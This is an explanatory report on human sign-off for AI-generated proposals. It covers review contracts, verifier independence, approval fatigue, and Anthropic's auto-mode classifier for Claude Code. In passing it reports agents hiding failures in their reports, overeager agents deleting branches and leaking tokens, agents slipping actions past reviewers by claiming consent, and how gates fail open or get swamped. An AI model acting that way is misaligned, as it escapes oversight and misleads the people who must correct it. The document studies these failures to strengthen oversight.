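# Human approval of AI-generated proposals: what reviewers must check, how they stay independent, and how false sign-off arises

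## What an approval gate is and what a review contract contains

An AI-generated proposal is an action, change, document or finding that an AI system has produced but that has not yet taken effect, such as a patch to a program, a bank transfer or a draft court filing. Many proposals now come from agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a terminal, a browser or email. An approval gate is a point in a process that a proposal cannot pass until an authorised person, the reviewer, accepts it. The reviewer's sign-off is a recorded statement that they did the required checks and accept the proposal.

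One practical reason for putting a person at the gate is that nobody can test an agent on everything it might do. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so no one can list the possible sequences of actions in advance, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Someone then has to judge an action when it comes up. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer their framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* partly as a response to it. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include human oversight among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, but warn that the evidence behind those principles varies considerably in maturity.

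Much depends on what the reviewer has to check, which an organisation can set out in a review contract. This is not an established industry term. Here it means the written terms of a review: who reviews, what they must check, on what evidence, what they may decide, and when the approval lapses.

### One proposal, from draft to record

In a hypothetical example, an online shop copies its customer database every night and keeps each copy for 90 days. An agent that looks for savings in the cloud bill proposes keeping each copy for 30 days instead.

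The proposal has to specify an exact change by naming the setting, the file, the database, and the old and new values, in this case 90 and 30. The agent then attaches its evidence. Each copy takes up 2 terabytes at $10 per terabyte a month, so the change would cut the monthly bill from $1,800 to $600. The agent also reports that no one in the past 12 months restored data from a copy more than 21 days old.

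How much of this is evidence depends on how well a reviewer can check it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a book-length technical review, treats an explanation that offers no practical check as context only. A reviewer needs something that could show the claim to be wrong, such as a test or a log they can query. The agent's sentence about restores becomes evidence once the reviewer can search the restore log.

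The owner and an independent expert reviewer then review the proposal. The owner is the person answerable for the system, money or document that the proposal would change, in this case the head of the customer data platform. The independent expert reviewer is a qualified person who neither produced nor requested the proposal and does not gain from its acceptance. An organisation may also add an AI reviewer before them. An AI reviewer is a model or classifier that accepts or blocks proposals, either before a person reviews them or in place of a person. Jarmak would give each check to the simplest mechanism that can do it: fixed rules for exact violations, a model where the rubric needs interpretation, and a named person for the final verdict. That ordering comes from one practitioner's account, and Jarmak says no independent measurement supports it.

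In the backup case, the damage happens during execution, the step after the decision. Once the new setting takes effect, the storage service deletes every copy between 31 and 90 days old. Changing the setting back to 90 does not recover them, and the shop would need two months to rebuild the same depth of history. This supports Jarmak's advice to place checkpoints before irreversible steps, because a checkpoint placed afterward can only document the result.

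Last, the system writes a record. An older version of *SWE-141*, an entry in NASA's handbook for software engineers, lists what may count as objective evidence that someone performed a check, including signatures, dated checklists, minutes with attendance lists, logged findings and short summaries of what the checker learned. A summary such as "the oldest copy anyone has needed was 52 days old" is much stronger evidence than a signature, which shows only that somebody signed. The summary is hard to write without having looked, and a second person can check whether it is true.

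### What the contract has to settle

The first item is the exact version under review. A reviewer should accept a particular file, which can be identified by a digest (a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if they change). The system that executes the change compares digests and stops if they don't match. Without this check, a reviewer can approve one version while the system runs another. Jarmak therefore tests gates by modifying an action after approval and checking whether the system requires a new approval.

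The contract also names the person who holds each role. Gaube and colleagues stress that an organisation has to set up oversight deliberately, by designating people, training them and giving them a place in its structure. Jarmak wants the named person to be able to reject the work, ask for evidence, narrow its scope or let it resume, because without those powers they would be accountable for work they cannot control.

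The owner and the expert check different things because they know different things. The owner judges need, scope, reversibility and cost, since the owner knows what the system is for and answers for the loss if it fails. The expert judges correctness, and tests it on evidence that the AI did not select, because even a true figure can mislead if it covers only a period that favours the proposal. In research cited by Mitchell and colleagues, agents also gave misleading accounts of their own reasoning or wrote reports that concealed failures.

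A reviewer should be able to make four decisions: accept, return with questions or changes, reject, and decline to judge. The fourth is easy to leave out, but without it, a reviewer who lacks the knowledge or time, or who discovers a conflict of interest, must either block a colleague's work for no stated reason or approve it anyway. Declining to judge sends the proposal to another qualified person and never counts as acceptance.

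A review contract should give reviewers enough time as well as a deadline. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and miss its errors. Jarmak cites a pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2024) in which time pressure made errors from this bias more severe but not more frequent. It is unknown whether software reviewers react the same way. Still, a reviewer given ten minutes for a two-hour check cannot complete it, whatever else the contract says.

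Approvals should also expire, because a month after the owner accepts a change, the shop may have a new legal duty to keep data or may be in the middle of restoring some. Jarmak asks teams to decide in advance what stays paused while a decision is pending, which event releases the pause and how the system rejects stale approvals. Silence is not approval, so if nobody answers, the old setting stays. Jarmak's audit looks for default acceptance as a sign that reviewers are going along with proposals instead of judging them.

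An approval gate needs a written exception for emergencies, because delay can do more harm than the change. Jarmak proposes recording who is responsible for the bypass, the reason for it, its scope, the evidence available at the time and the follow-up due. If bypasses go unrecorded, people tend to use them routinely when they are in a hurry.

### A contract for the backup proposal

The following contract is invented, like the shop.

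Suppose a cost-saving agent run by the finance operations team proposes changing `retention_days` from 90 to 30 for the customer database. The review contract identifies the change file by the digest on the cover sheet, and any edit voids every acceptance. It names two reviewers. One is the owner, who is the head of the customer data platform, and the other is an independent expert, a recovery engineer from another division with no savings target. Each reviewer can accept, return, reject or decline to judge, and the change runs only if both accept. They have five working days, with two hours of the expert's working time kept free for the review. If a reviewer doesn't answer, retention stays at 90 days. Approval expires 14 days after the second acceptance, or at once if anyone opens a data-loss incident. The contract also requires a record of each reviewer's name, decision, time, digest and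 findings in their own words.

| Check | Who | What satisfies it | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Owner | Recent storage invoices and the budget they strain | The agent's remark that storage is expensive |
| Scope | Owner | A list, exported from the backup system, of every database under this policy | The title of the change |
| Reversibility | Owner | A written statement that the deletion is permanent, and a decision on whether to archive the old copies first | "We can set it back to 90" |
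| Cost | Owner | The $1,200 monthly saving set against the loss if older data is needed, plus the legal team's answer on duties to keep data | The saving alone |
| Correctness: is 30 days enough? | Expert | Every restore request on file, from the expert's own search with no date filter | The agent's 12-month summary |
| Correctness: do the remaining copies work? | Expert | Test restores from copies that the expert picks, one of them close to 30 days old | A log line reading "backup succeeded" |
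| Correctness: does the change do only this? | Expert | A dry run that lists the copies it would delete | The agent's description of the change |

Suppose the expert runs the search without a date filter and finds a restore from 14 months ago. A faulty import had corrupted customer addresses and nobody noticed for weeks, so the engineers had to go back 52 days for a clean copy. The agent's statement about the past 12 months was accurate but left out this relevant case. The expert returns the proposal and suggests 60 days, which would still save $600 a month. The agent drafts the new version, the digest changes, and both reviewers decide again.

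### How independent the expert has to be

Engineers who build spacecraft and nuclear plants have long had to define what makes a checker independent. Their discipline is called independent verification and validation (IV&V). Verification asks whether a product conforms to its requirements, and validation asks whether it serves its intended use. The main standard is the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' IEEE 1012, whose current edition, IEEE 1012-2024, was published in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025). It sets process requirements by "integrity level", with stricter requirements for more critical systems (IEEE, 2024). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software*, revised in 2013, endorses the 2004 edition for safety systems in nuclear plants, with clarifications and exceptions. NASA's *Independent Verification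 and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) also uses IEEE 1012 for additional technical definitions.

The current version of NASA's *SWE-141* sets out independence along these lines:

- Technical independence: the verifiers took no part in developing the system.
- Managerial independence: they answer to a separate chain of command, and they choose the scope, methods and schedule of their own analysis.
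- Financial independence: someone outside the development organisation controls their budget.

NASA also prohibits any "actual or perceived" conflict of interest between developer and verifier, and bars a verifier that belongs to a company associated with the developer.

Each condition blocks a different kind of influence. A recovery engineer who helped design the shop's backup policy would tend to repeat its assumptions, even when working honestly. If the engineer and the platform team report to the same director, and that director has promised the savings, the engineer has a reason to review leniently. If the savings programme pays for the review hours, it can stop paying after an unwelcome answer. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the proposing agent, and given the agent's summary, has a weak claim to technical independence because it would also tend to repeat the assumptions behind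 the proposal.

Independent verification and validation (IV&V) is expensive, and NASA does not require it for every project. Its rule covers human spaceflight, projects that cost more than $1 billion over their life and those with significant radioactive material. It also covers a second tier of mostly cheaper projects if their payloads fall in the two strictest risk classes, along with any others that the agency selects. A project that meets the criteria but gets no agency funding for IV&V must pay for it or obtain a formal waiver. When the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel recommended such a threshold in 2012, it wanted an accountable individual to accept and document the risk of going without IV&V. A small company can do the same. If it has no second recovery engineer, the owner should record that no independent check took place, so that nobody later assumes the approval included one.

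Verifiers need access as much as distance. NASA requires its projects to ensure that suppliers let verifiers see the software and related material. The verifiers' questions also apply to the backup case: whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it should not, and how it will respond under adverse conditions. Asking the third question uncovers the 52-day restore. But NASA describes the product of IV&V as conclusions that inform the project's decisions, which gives verifiers less power than being able to stop a decision.

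### When a gate can change what happens

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk and identify four conditions a person must meet to do that. Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A reviewer with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, lacks it. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and to know which action would avert it. Self-control means being able to decide on a course of action and carry it through. A job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander can make this impossible. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk.

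On their account, the first three together make someone morally responsible, so they define effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It follows that an organisation has no grounds for blaming a reviewer if it has taken away their power to refuse or their means to understand. People's perceptions of their own role seem consistent with this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that, in an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one.

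Jarmak turns the four conditions into an audit of a running gate. Applied to the backup change, the audit looks like this:

| Condition | Question about the running gate | A sign of failure in the backup case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can this person stop or alter this exact action? | The expert clicks "reject" and the nightly job shortens retention anyway |
| Epistemic access | Can they inspect the inputs, the target and the consequences before deciding? | The expert has no login for the restore log |
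| Self-control | Can they decide without a forced default or an impossible queue? | The request turns into an acceptance after 24 hours |
| Fitting intentions | Does the role include this risk, and is the person ready to inspect it? | The owner believes the review is only about the budget |

Jarmak wants the answers to come from traces of real executions, since a policy document will usually describe a gate that works. The book describes two failures from its author's own systems. An approval queue was meant to reserve certain decisions for people, but some of its components were missing, and scripts could run without passing through it. A separate check was supposed to block code changes until someone had reproduced the fault, but it stopped enforcing anything when a required program was absent, which engineers call failing open. Both controls looked right on a diagram. Jarmak recommends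 testing a gate by pushing a rejection through it and breaking its dependencies on purpose, in a contained environment, because a failed test on the live system would itself be an incident.

Jarmak also separates mechanical gates from attentional ones. A mechanical gate blocks an action until a condition is met, such as the presence of a valid signature, but meeting the condition may not prove what people think it proves. An attentional gate shows a person evidence and requires a decision, but the person may click without thinking. The backup contract needs both kinds, because a person must judge whether 30 days is enough and a program must stop the change if that person says no. An instruction in the agent's memory to ask before deleting anything is neither kind, since nothing enforces it.

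Fitting intentions are the hardest of the four to design for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly, but argues that satisfying, motivating work could make fitting intentions more likely. The rules on independence address the same problem by keeping people with the wrong incentives out of the role.

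*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes up a related test from the philosophy of autonomous weapons, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed in 2018 and called tracing. A system's behaviour must be traceable to a human who understood the system and could influence it. A manager who is formally responsible but neither understands the system nor can change it fails this test.

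All of this is stronger as an argument than as an empirical finding. Jarmak grades the support for these gate audits as directional only, and notes that Sterz and colleagues offer no empirical validation of their framework. The four conditions are plausible requirements, but nobody has shown that a gate that meets all of them catches most errors.

### Green's survey of 41 policies, and the replies

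The best-known case against relying on human approval is Green (2021), *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by their central demand. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven go further and call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

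Green first objects that people mostly cannot do what these policies require of them. A rule against solely automated decisions encourages token human involvement. Allowing human discretion does not fix the other policies, because people are poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad. Police in London judged a face recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were, and judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants. Explanations, the usual remedy, sometimes increased trust in wrong recommendations. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

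Green's second objection is that requiring a human check that doesn't work is worse than requiring none, because it makes a flawed system look safe and shifts blame to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false face recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green proposes that agencies justify both the algorithm and the human check in writing, with evidence that the check works, and use neither until after public review and approval.

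Sterz and colleagues answer that the research is mixed overall. They point to studies in which operators did catch a machine's errors, and to designs that help. In one, the machine produces a set of answers built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, that answer is used without a person choosing; otherwise a person picks from the set. On certain tasks, this made joint decisions more accurate. Green also accepts that some improvement is possible, and mentions "cognitive forcing", such as making people commit to a view before they see the machine's. Jarmak describes an experiment on this by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) with 199 participants. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance where explanations had not, but did not eliminate it, and participants liked the most effective versions least.

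Gaube and colleagues supply the missing definition, measuring oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: a person takes over when the system fails, a person detects its errors, or person and machine together outperform either alone. They also divide the work among a person who corrects individual outputs, developers who watch for trends across many cases, and compliance staff who enforce the rules. This partly concedes Green's point, because oversight no longer depends entirely on one reviewer at one moment. They offer a framework and a template, but leave the question of when oversight works largely open.

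Mitchell and colleagues think that agents have made matters worse. An agent's user is also its overseer, and faces long, fast streams of plans and tool calls along with repeated requests for permission. This leads to approval fatigue, in which reviewers scrutinize requests less as they pile up. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop helps only if that person can independently see what the agent is doing, and that current products mostly show what the agent reports about itself.

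The disagreement narrows when we consider whether the reviewer can test the answer before deciding. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people. A judge can't check on the day whether a defendant will reoffend, and the algorithm is used because it predicts better than the judge does. Jarmak observes that code review is unusual because the reviewer can read the exact change, run tests, look at its history and delay the merge. A test restore offers a similar check. So Green's pessimism probably applies most strongly where a reviewer can only form an opinion, and less where there is an easy, decisive test and the reviewer has time to run it. In both settings, his demand about the burden of proof still applies, and an organisation that relies on a gate should be able to show that its reviewers catch errors there.

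### Three ways an approval can fail

People often describe any bad approval as a rubber stamp, which runs together failures that have different causes and different cures.

Sometimes a change goes through without anyone seeking approval, either because the agent has credentials that let it edit the retention setting directly or because the gate fails open. Comparing executed changes with recorded approvals reveals any change that was never approved. The problem can be fixed mechanically, by removing the agent's credentials or making the system refuse any change that lacks an acceptance for its digest.

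Sign-off without review means that a real person approved a proposal without doing the checks that approval implies, for example when the head of the platform clicks "accept" between two meetings. The name, time and digest in the record are all correct, so the failure is hard to see from the record alone. Approval fatigue, automation bias and queues too long to review properly all lead to it. An organisation can look for it by repeating a sample of reviews, or by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. It can also ask reviewers for something they could learn only by doing the check. Jarmak prefers questions tied to the evidence over "Have you reviewed this?" For the backups, a good question would be "What is the oldest copy anyone has ever needed, and when did they need it?"

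A fabricated sign-off is a record or claim that someone approved something when they did not. For example, an agent might write "approved by the head of platform" in a ticket when the head of platform has never heard of the change. The simplest check is to ask her. A cryptographic signature from a key only she controls can make forgery much harder, but it doesn't prevent sign-off without review, because she can sign a change she hasn't read.

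Fabrication in this sense does not require intent to deceive. If a request times out after 24 hours and the software logs "approved" beside the expert's name, it has recorded a decision she never made. The same is true if she accepted the 60-day version and the software attaches her acceptance to the 30-day one.

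## Permission prompts in coding agents

The hypothetical shop reviews its backup proposal once, over five working days. A coding agent can produce hundreds of much smaller proposals in a day, often single commands. Developers using Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to have to approve nearly all of its proposals themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic shifted most of these approvals to an AI reviewer called auto mode and published the figures behind its decision.

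### How the prompts worked

Claude Code works on a developer's own files through a terminal or a code editor. Under the original default, it could read code freely but needed approval before changing anything. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) describes a prompt for every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The developer saw the command and chose whether to let it run. This setting still exists as Manual mode.

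The prompt's one real strength as an approval gate was that the developer approved the exact command that would run. But it set almost no rules for the review. Nobody told the developer what to check or how long to take, and the reviewer was the same person who had asked for the work and wanted it finished.

Developers could also avoid the prompts by writing an "allow rule" that approved a type of command in advance, clicking "don't ask again", or starting the agent in bypass mode, which skips permission checks and which Anthropic recommends only for isolated machines. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were very broad. A rule that lets the agent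 run any Python program, for example, allows almost everything, because a Python program can delete files or start other commands. About 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

For many developers, the realistic alternative to an AI reviewer was no review. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows that the risk of skipping review was real. It lists incidents from the company's own log in which an agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

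### What auto mode checks

In auto mode, the agent can usually read files and edit files inside the project without review, since a developer can inspect and undo those edits later. A classifier, which is a second AI model, reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material more carefully and makes the final decision. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two together blocked only 0.4%. However, the full system missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone.

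That 17% is a rough figure because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of the cases Anthropic collected came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so a person had already caught what the classifier was being tested on. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

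To make such mistakes less likely, Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands but removes the agent's commentary. Otherwise the agent could get an action through review by claiming that the user had approved something earlier. The classifier is itself a Claude model, which limits its independence, but it does not rely on the agent's account of events.

Under the current rules in Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, a user who wants to clear a block must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough because it leaves out the branch. The approval normally covers one action, and some blocks stay in place whatever the user says.

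Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier enforces these limits by rereading the conversation, so a limit can be lost if the software drops that message when it shortens a long session. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to write a rule that blocks the command.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the prompts return. If the classifier returns no verdict, the action does not run. Some requests still go directly to a person, including any command that the user or organisation has set to always require a prompt.

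### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature in March 2026 as a research preview for Team customers. On 7 August the company announced that auto mode would become the default for individual subscribers and Team customers, and the change took effect on 14 August, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though some got a one-time prompt asking whether to switch. Enterprise customers, and those who use Claude through its API or a cloud provider, still had to opt in.

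That exception has since ended. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode by default, on every plan and provider. That version was out by 28 September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the new default. Administrators can still turn auto mode off, and a session whose model does not support it starts in Manual mode. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would also become the default the following week in most of its general Claude apps, for individual and Team subscribers.

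In March the default rules blocked the agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch. According to the current documentation, the agent can now do this in the repository where it is working, unless the repository's own protections prevent it. The classifier still blocks the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no person has approved, so the review of finished code remains a separate check.

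### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for the change is a comparison between people and the classifier. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

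Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six the tester blocked a command that the classifier allowed. Tester and classifier agreed on the other 247, blocking 137 and allowing 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
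| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The second column helps show whether a person would be a useful backup to the classifier. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of those. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to spot too. In this sample, adding the testers' decisions would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A real backup reviewer might do better, because they would see far fewer prompts and know that each one had already passed a first check.

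Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. However, Anthropic does not state whether the position of the dangerous prompt was random. If it was not, some of the fall could reflect differences between testers. For instance, the testers who reached the 50th prompt may have been those who clicked through prompts fastest.

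Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early on. Perhaps they never had a habit of reading prompts, did not understand what the commands did, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage.

This last possibility is the biggest problem with applying the result to ordinary work. Unlike developers working on their own company's database, the testers did not own the code, would not have to repair any damage and knew little about what was normal in that environment. However, people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, which would push the result the other way. I expect the gap to shrink among experienced owners of a system, but the study provides no basis for estimating by how much.

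An outside vendor ran the sessions, but Anthropic commissioned the study, published the results and sells the product that they favour. The comparison also left out harmless commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 89% is therefore meaningful only alongside the low false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured separately in March.

I think the study is good evidence that people clicking through prompts miss most of the obvious dangers, but much weaker evidence about careful reviewers. Anthropic itself wrote in March that moving to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action by hand.

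### What approval rates can and cannot show

Anthropic's usage data comes from real work, so it avoids the problem of the artificial setting but has others. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% the company reported in March. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but accepts that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. If only one command in 100 should have been refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, which is more than users did. A reviewer who refused 3% of commands at random would have the same 97% approval rate as one who read every command closely and refused 3%. Telling them apart requires knowing which commands were dangerous, as the vendor did in the tester study.

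Anthropic contrasts the 97% with users' responses to an agent's plan for a whole piece of work, which they reject 39% of the time. It infers that people examine plans more closely. That may well be true, but the rejections may have little to do with safety. A developer might turn down a sound plan because they prefer another library or want a smaller change. The prompt also includes the option "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell the agent what to change. A count of rejections therefore mixes refusals with ordinary requests for revision, which a review contract would record as separate decisions.

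The company also compared how often harmful actions occurred with manual approval and in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, where 0 was a reversible action in the local workspace, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level tested.

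These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk of an ordinary session. Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, and if users followed that advice, serious damage would have been more possible in manual sessions whether a person or the classifier reviewed the commands. The flagging could also have lowered auto mode's rate by adding harmless sessions to that group, if the pipeline tended to flag sessions in which the classifier had stopped something. The result fits the claim that auto mode prevents harm, but a fair test would randomly assign similar tasks to each mode.

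Outside firms have also tested the classifier at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Some of the attacks came from a set that Anthropic never had access to, so the improvement did not come only from fitting known examples.

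Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models through hostile content, and none succeeded in auto mode. Even with permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. The test therefore provides little evidence about the classifier, because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without it.

### Attention as a budget

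If reviewers tire, each request for approval has a cost beyond the seconds it takes, because it leaves less attention for the next one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a simple model of this. A reviewer is fully reliable up to a certain number of requests, called the capacity *C*. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches a floor of 20%. For the request at position *ℓ* in the queue, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

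*r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))*

Suppose that the capacity is 25 and an agent takes 100 actions in a day. Ten are dangerous, and they come at regular intervals, as every tenth action. If the developer has to approve everything, the formula gives these chances of catching each one:

| Position of the dangerous action | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 10th and 20th | 100% each |
| 30th | 90% |
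| 40th | 70% |
| 50th | 50% |
| 60th | 30% |
| 70th, 80th, 90th and 100th | 20% each |

In total, the developer catches an average of 5.2 of the ten dangerous actions. Suppose a machine screens the actions first and sends only 25 to the developer, including eight of the dangerous ones. The other two run without review. The developer never exceeds capacity and catches all eight, and so stops more dangerous actions with a quarter as many prompts.

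The benefit depends on the quality of the screen and on the workload. If the screen had forwarded only five of the dangerous actions to the developer, the developer could have caught at most five, slightly fewer than with no screen. With only 25 actions in the day, the developer could check them all reliably, and a screen could only do harm by withholding dangerous ones.

Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled agent actions, many of them deliberately difficult, with an AI model scoring the unclear cases for risk. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of actions for approval and let 42% of dangerous actions through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% and let 22% of dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when every action was sent. An attacker could also bury one malicious action among many harmless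 requests and wait for the reviewer to tire.

None of these results measure how real people behave. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and the finding that too many requests reduce safety follows from that assumption. One person judged which actions counted as dangerous. When three AI-simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk labelled the same actions, they agreed only moderately. The most relaxed called 87 actions safe, while the most cautious called 45 safe. Turan presents the result as a reason to run a human study and credits earlier research with the underlying ideas.

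The tester study offers a rough check on the example's assumptions. It also found a decline in the catch rate, but from about 17% rather than 100%. If the example uses a rate of 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% after that, a developer who reviews everything catches about 1.1 of the ten dangerous actions. With the screen, they catch about 1.4 of the eight that reach them. Saving attention barely helps if the reviewer misses most dangers even when fresh. On these figures, the large gain comes from letting the machine block actions itself, as auto mode does.

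### Fewer decisions for people

The case for auto mode is that people should spend their effort on the few decisions where their judgement matters, such as whether a plan makes sense or whether a finished change is good enough, while a machine screens the hundreds of commands in between. Auto mode also suits how developers now want to use agents. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three pull requests when it stopped at 5 a.m. Nobody could have approved each command through the night. Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, but this figure measures convenience and is not direct evidence of safety.

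A developer who does not read each command does not learn which systems the agent touched, what failed or what it tried next. The Nuro engineer can read the finished code in the morning, but if an agent changed a permission or altered a database overnight, that change may not appear in any of the three pull requests. When something breaks, the person responsible has to reconstruct events they would otherwise have watched.

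Approving a plan does not fully replace that knowledge. A plan describes intended actions. The agent issues the commands later, and nothing like the digest in the backup example ties them to what the developer approved. One plan-approval option in Claude Code also switches the session to auto mode, which leaves the classifier to check whether each command is within what the user asked for.

How much is lost depends on how much people were learning from the prompts. A developer who approved a command without reading it learned nothing from the prompt. Claude Code keeps a transcript of each session, which its default rules block the agent from altering, so a developer can check later what ran. But the transcript helps only if someone reads it, and by then any irreversible action has already taken effect. Anthropic's figures cover dangerous commands and harmful sessions, but not whether developers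 under either system could explain afterwards what their agent had done.

Some users approve actions themselves when the stakes are higher. The Nuro engineer goes back to manual approval when the agent comments on a colleague's code. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, checks each action by hand when working on production systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve emails and other messages to people. Vorwerck chose to feature these customers, so they are not a representative sample, but their exceptions match Vorwerck's advice to keep personally reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems.

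Anthropic has built a similar division into Claude Duet, an assistant it introduced on 21 October 2026. Inc. Russia reported that Duet uses the same classifier as Claude Code but shows the user the action and waits for consent before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes something. It cannot trade securities or move money between accounts, even with approval.

Reserving prompts for serious actions should reduce fatigue, but the tester study suggests that rarity alone won't make people read them. Most testers approved the dangerous command even near the start of a session. Questions tied to the evidence, which Jarmak recommends for any approval gate, might work better here.

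## Code owners and pull requests written by AI

Auto mode takes most decisions about individual commands away from the developer, but its default rules still stop the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved. A pull request is a proposal to change shared code. It shows the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the current and proposed code, and reviewers attach their comments and decisions to it. Once someone merges it, the changes join the main branch, the version from which a company usually builds its product.

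A colleague of the author customarily reviews a pull request, which gives the review some independence, but this custom is based on the assumption that the author is a person.

### What a protected branch enforces

The online shop from the backup example could keep its retention setting in a file on GitHub, a platform that hosts code. The agent would then open a pull request that changes the setting from 90 to 30. Whether anyone has to approve it depends on how the shop has set up the main branch. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that an administrator can protect a branch and require a certain number of approvals from people with write access (permission to change the code). GitHub then blocks the merge until the pull request has those approvals.

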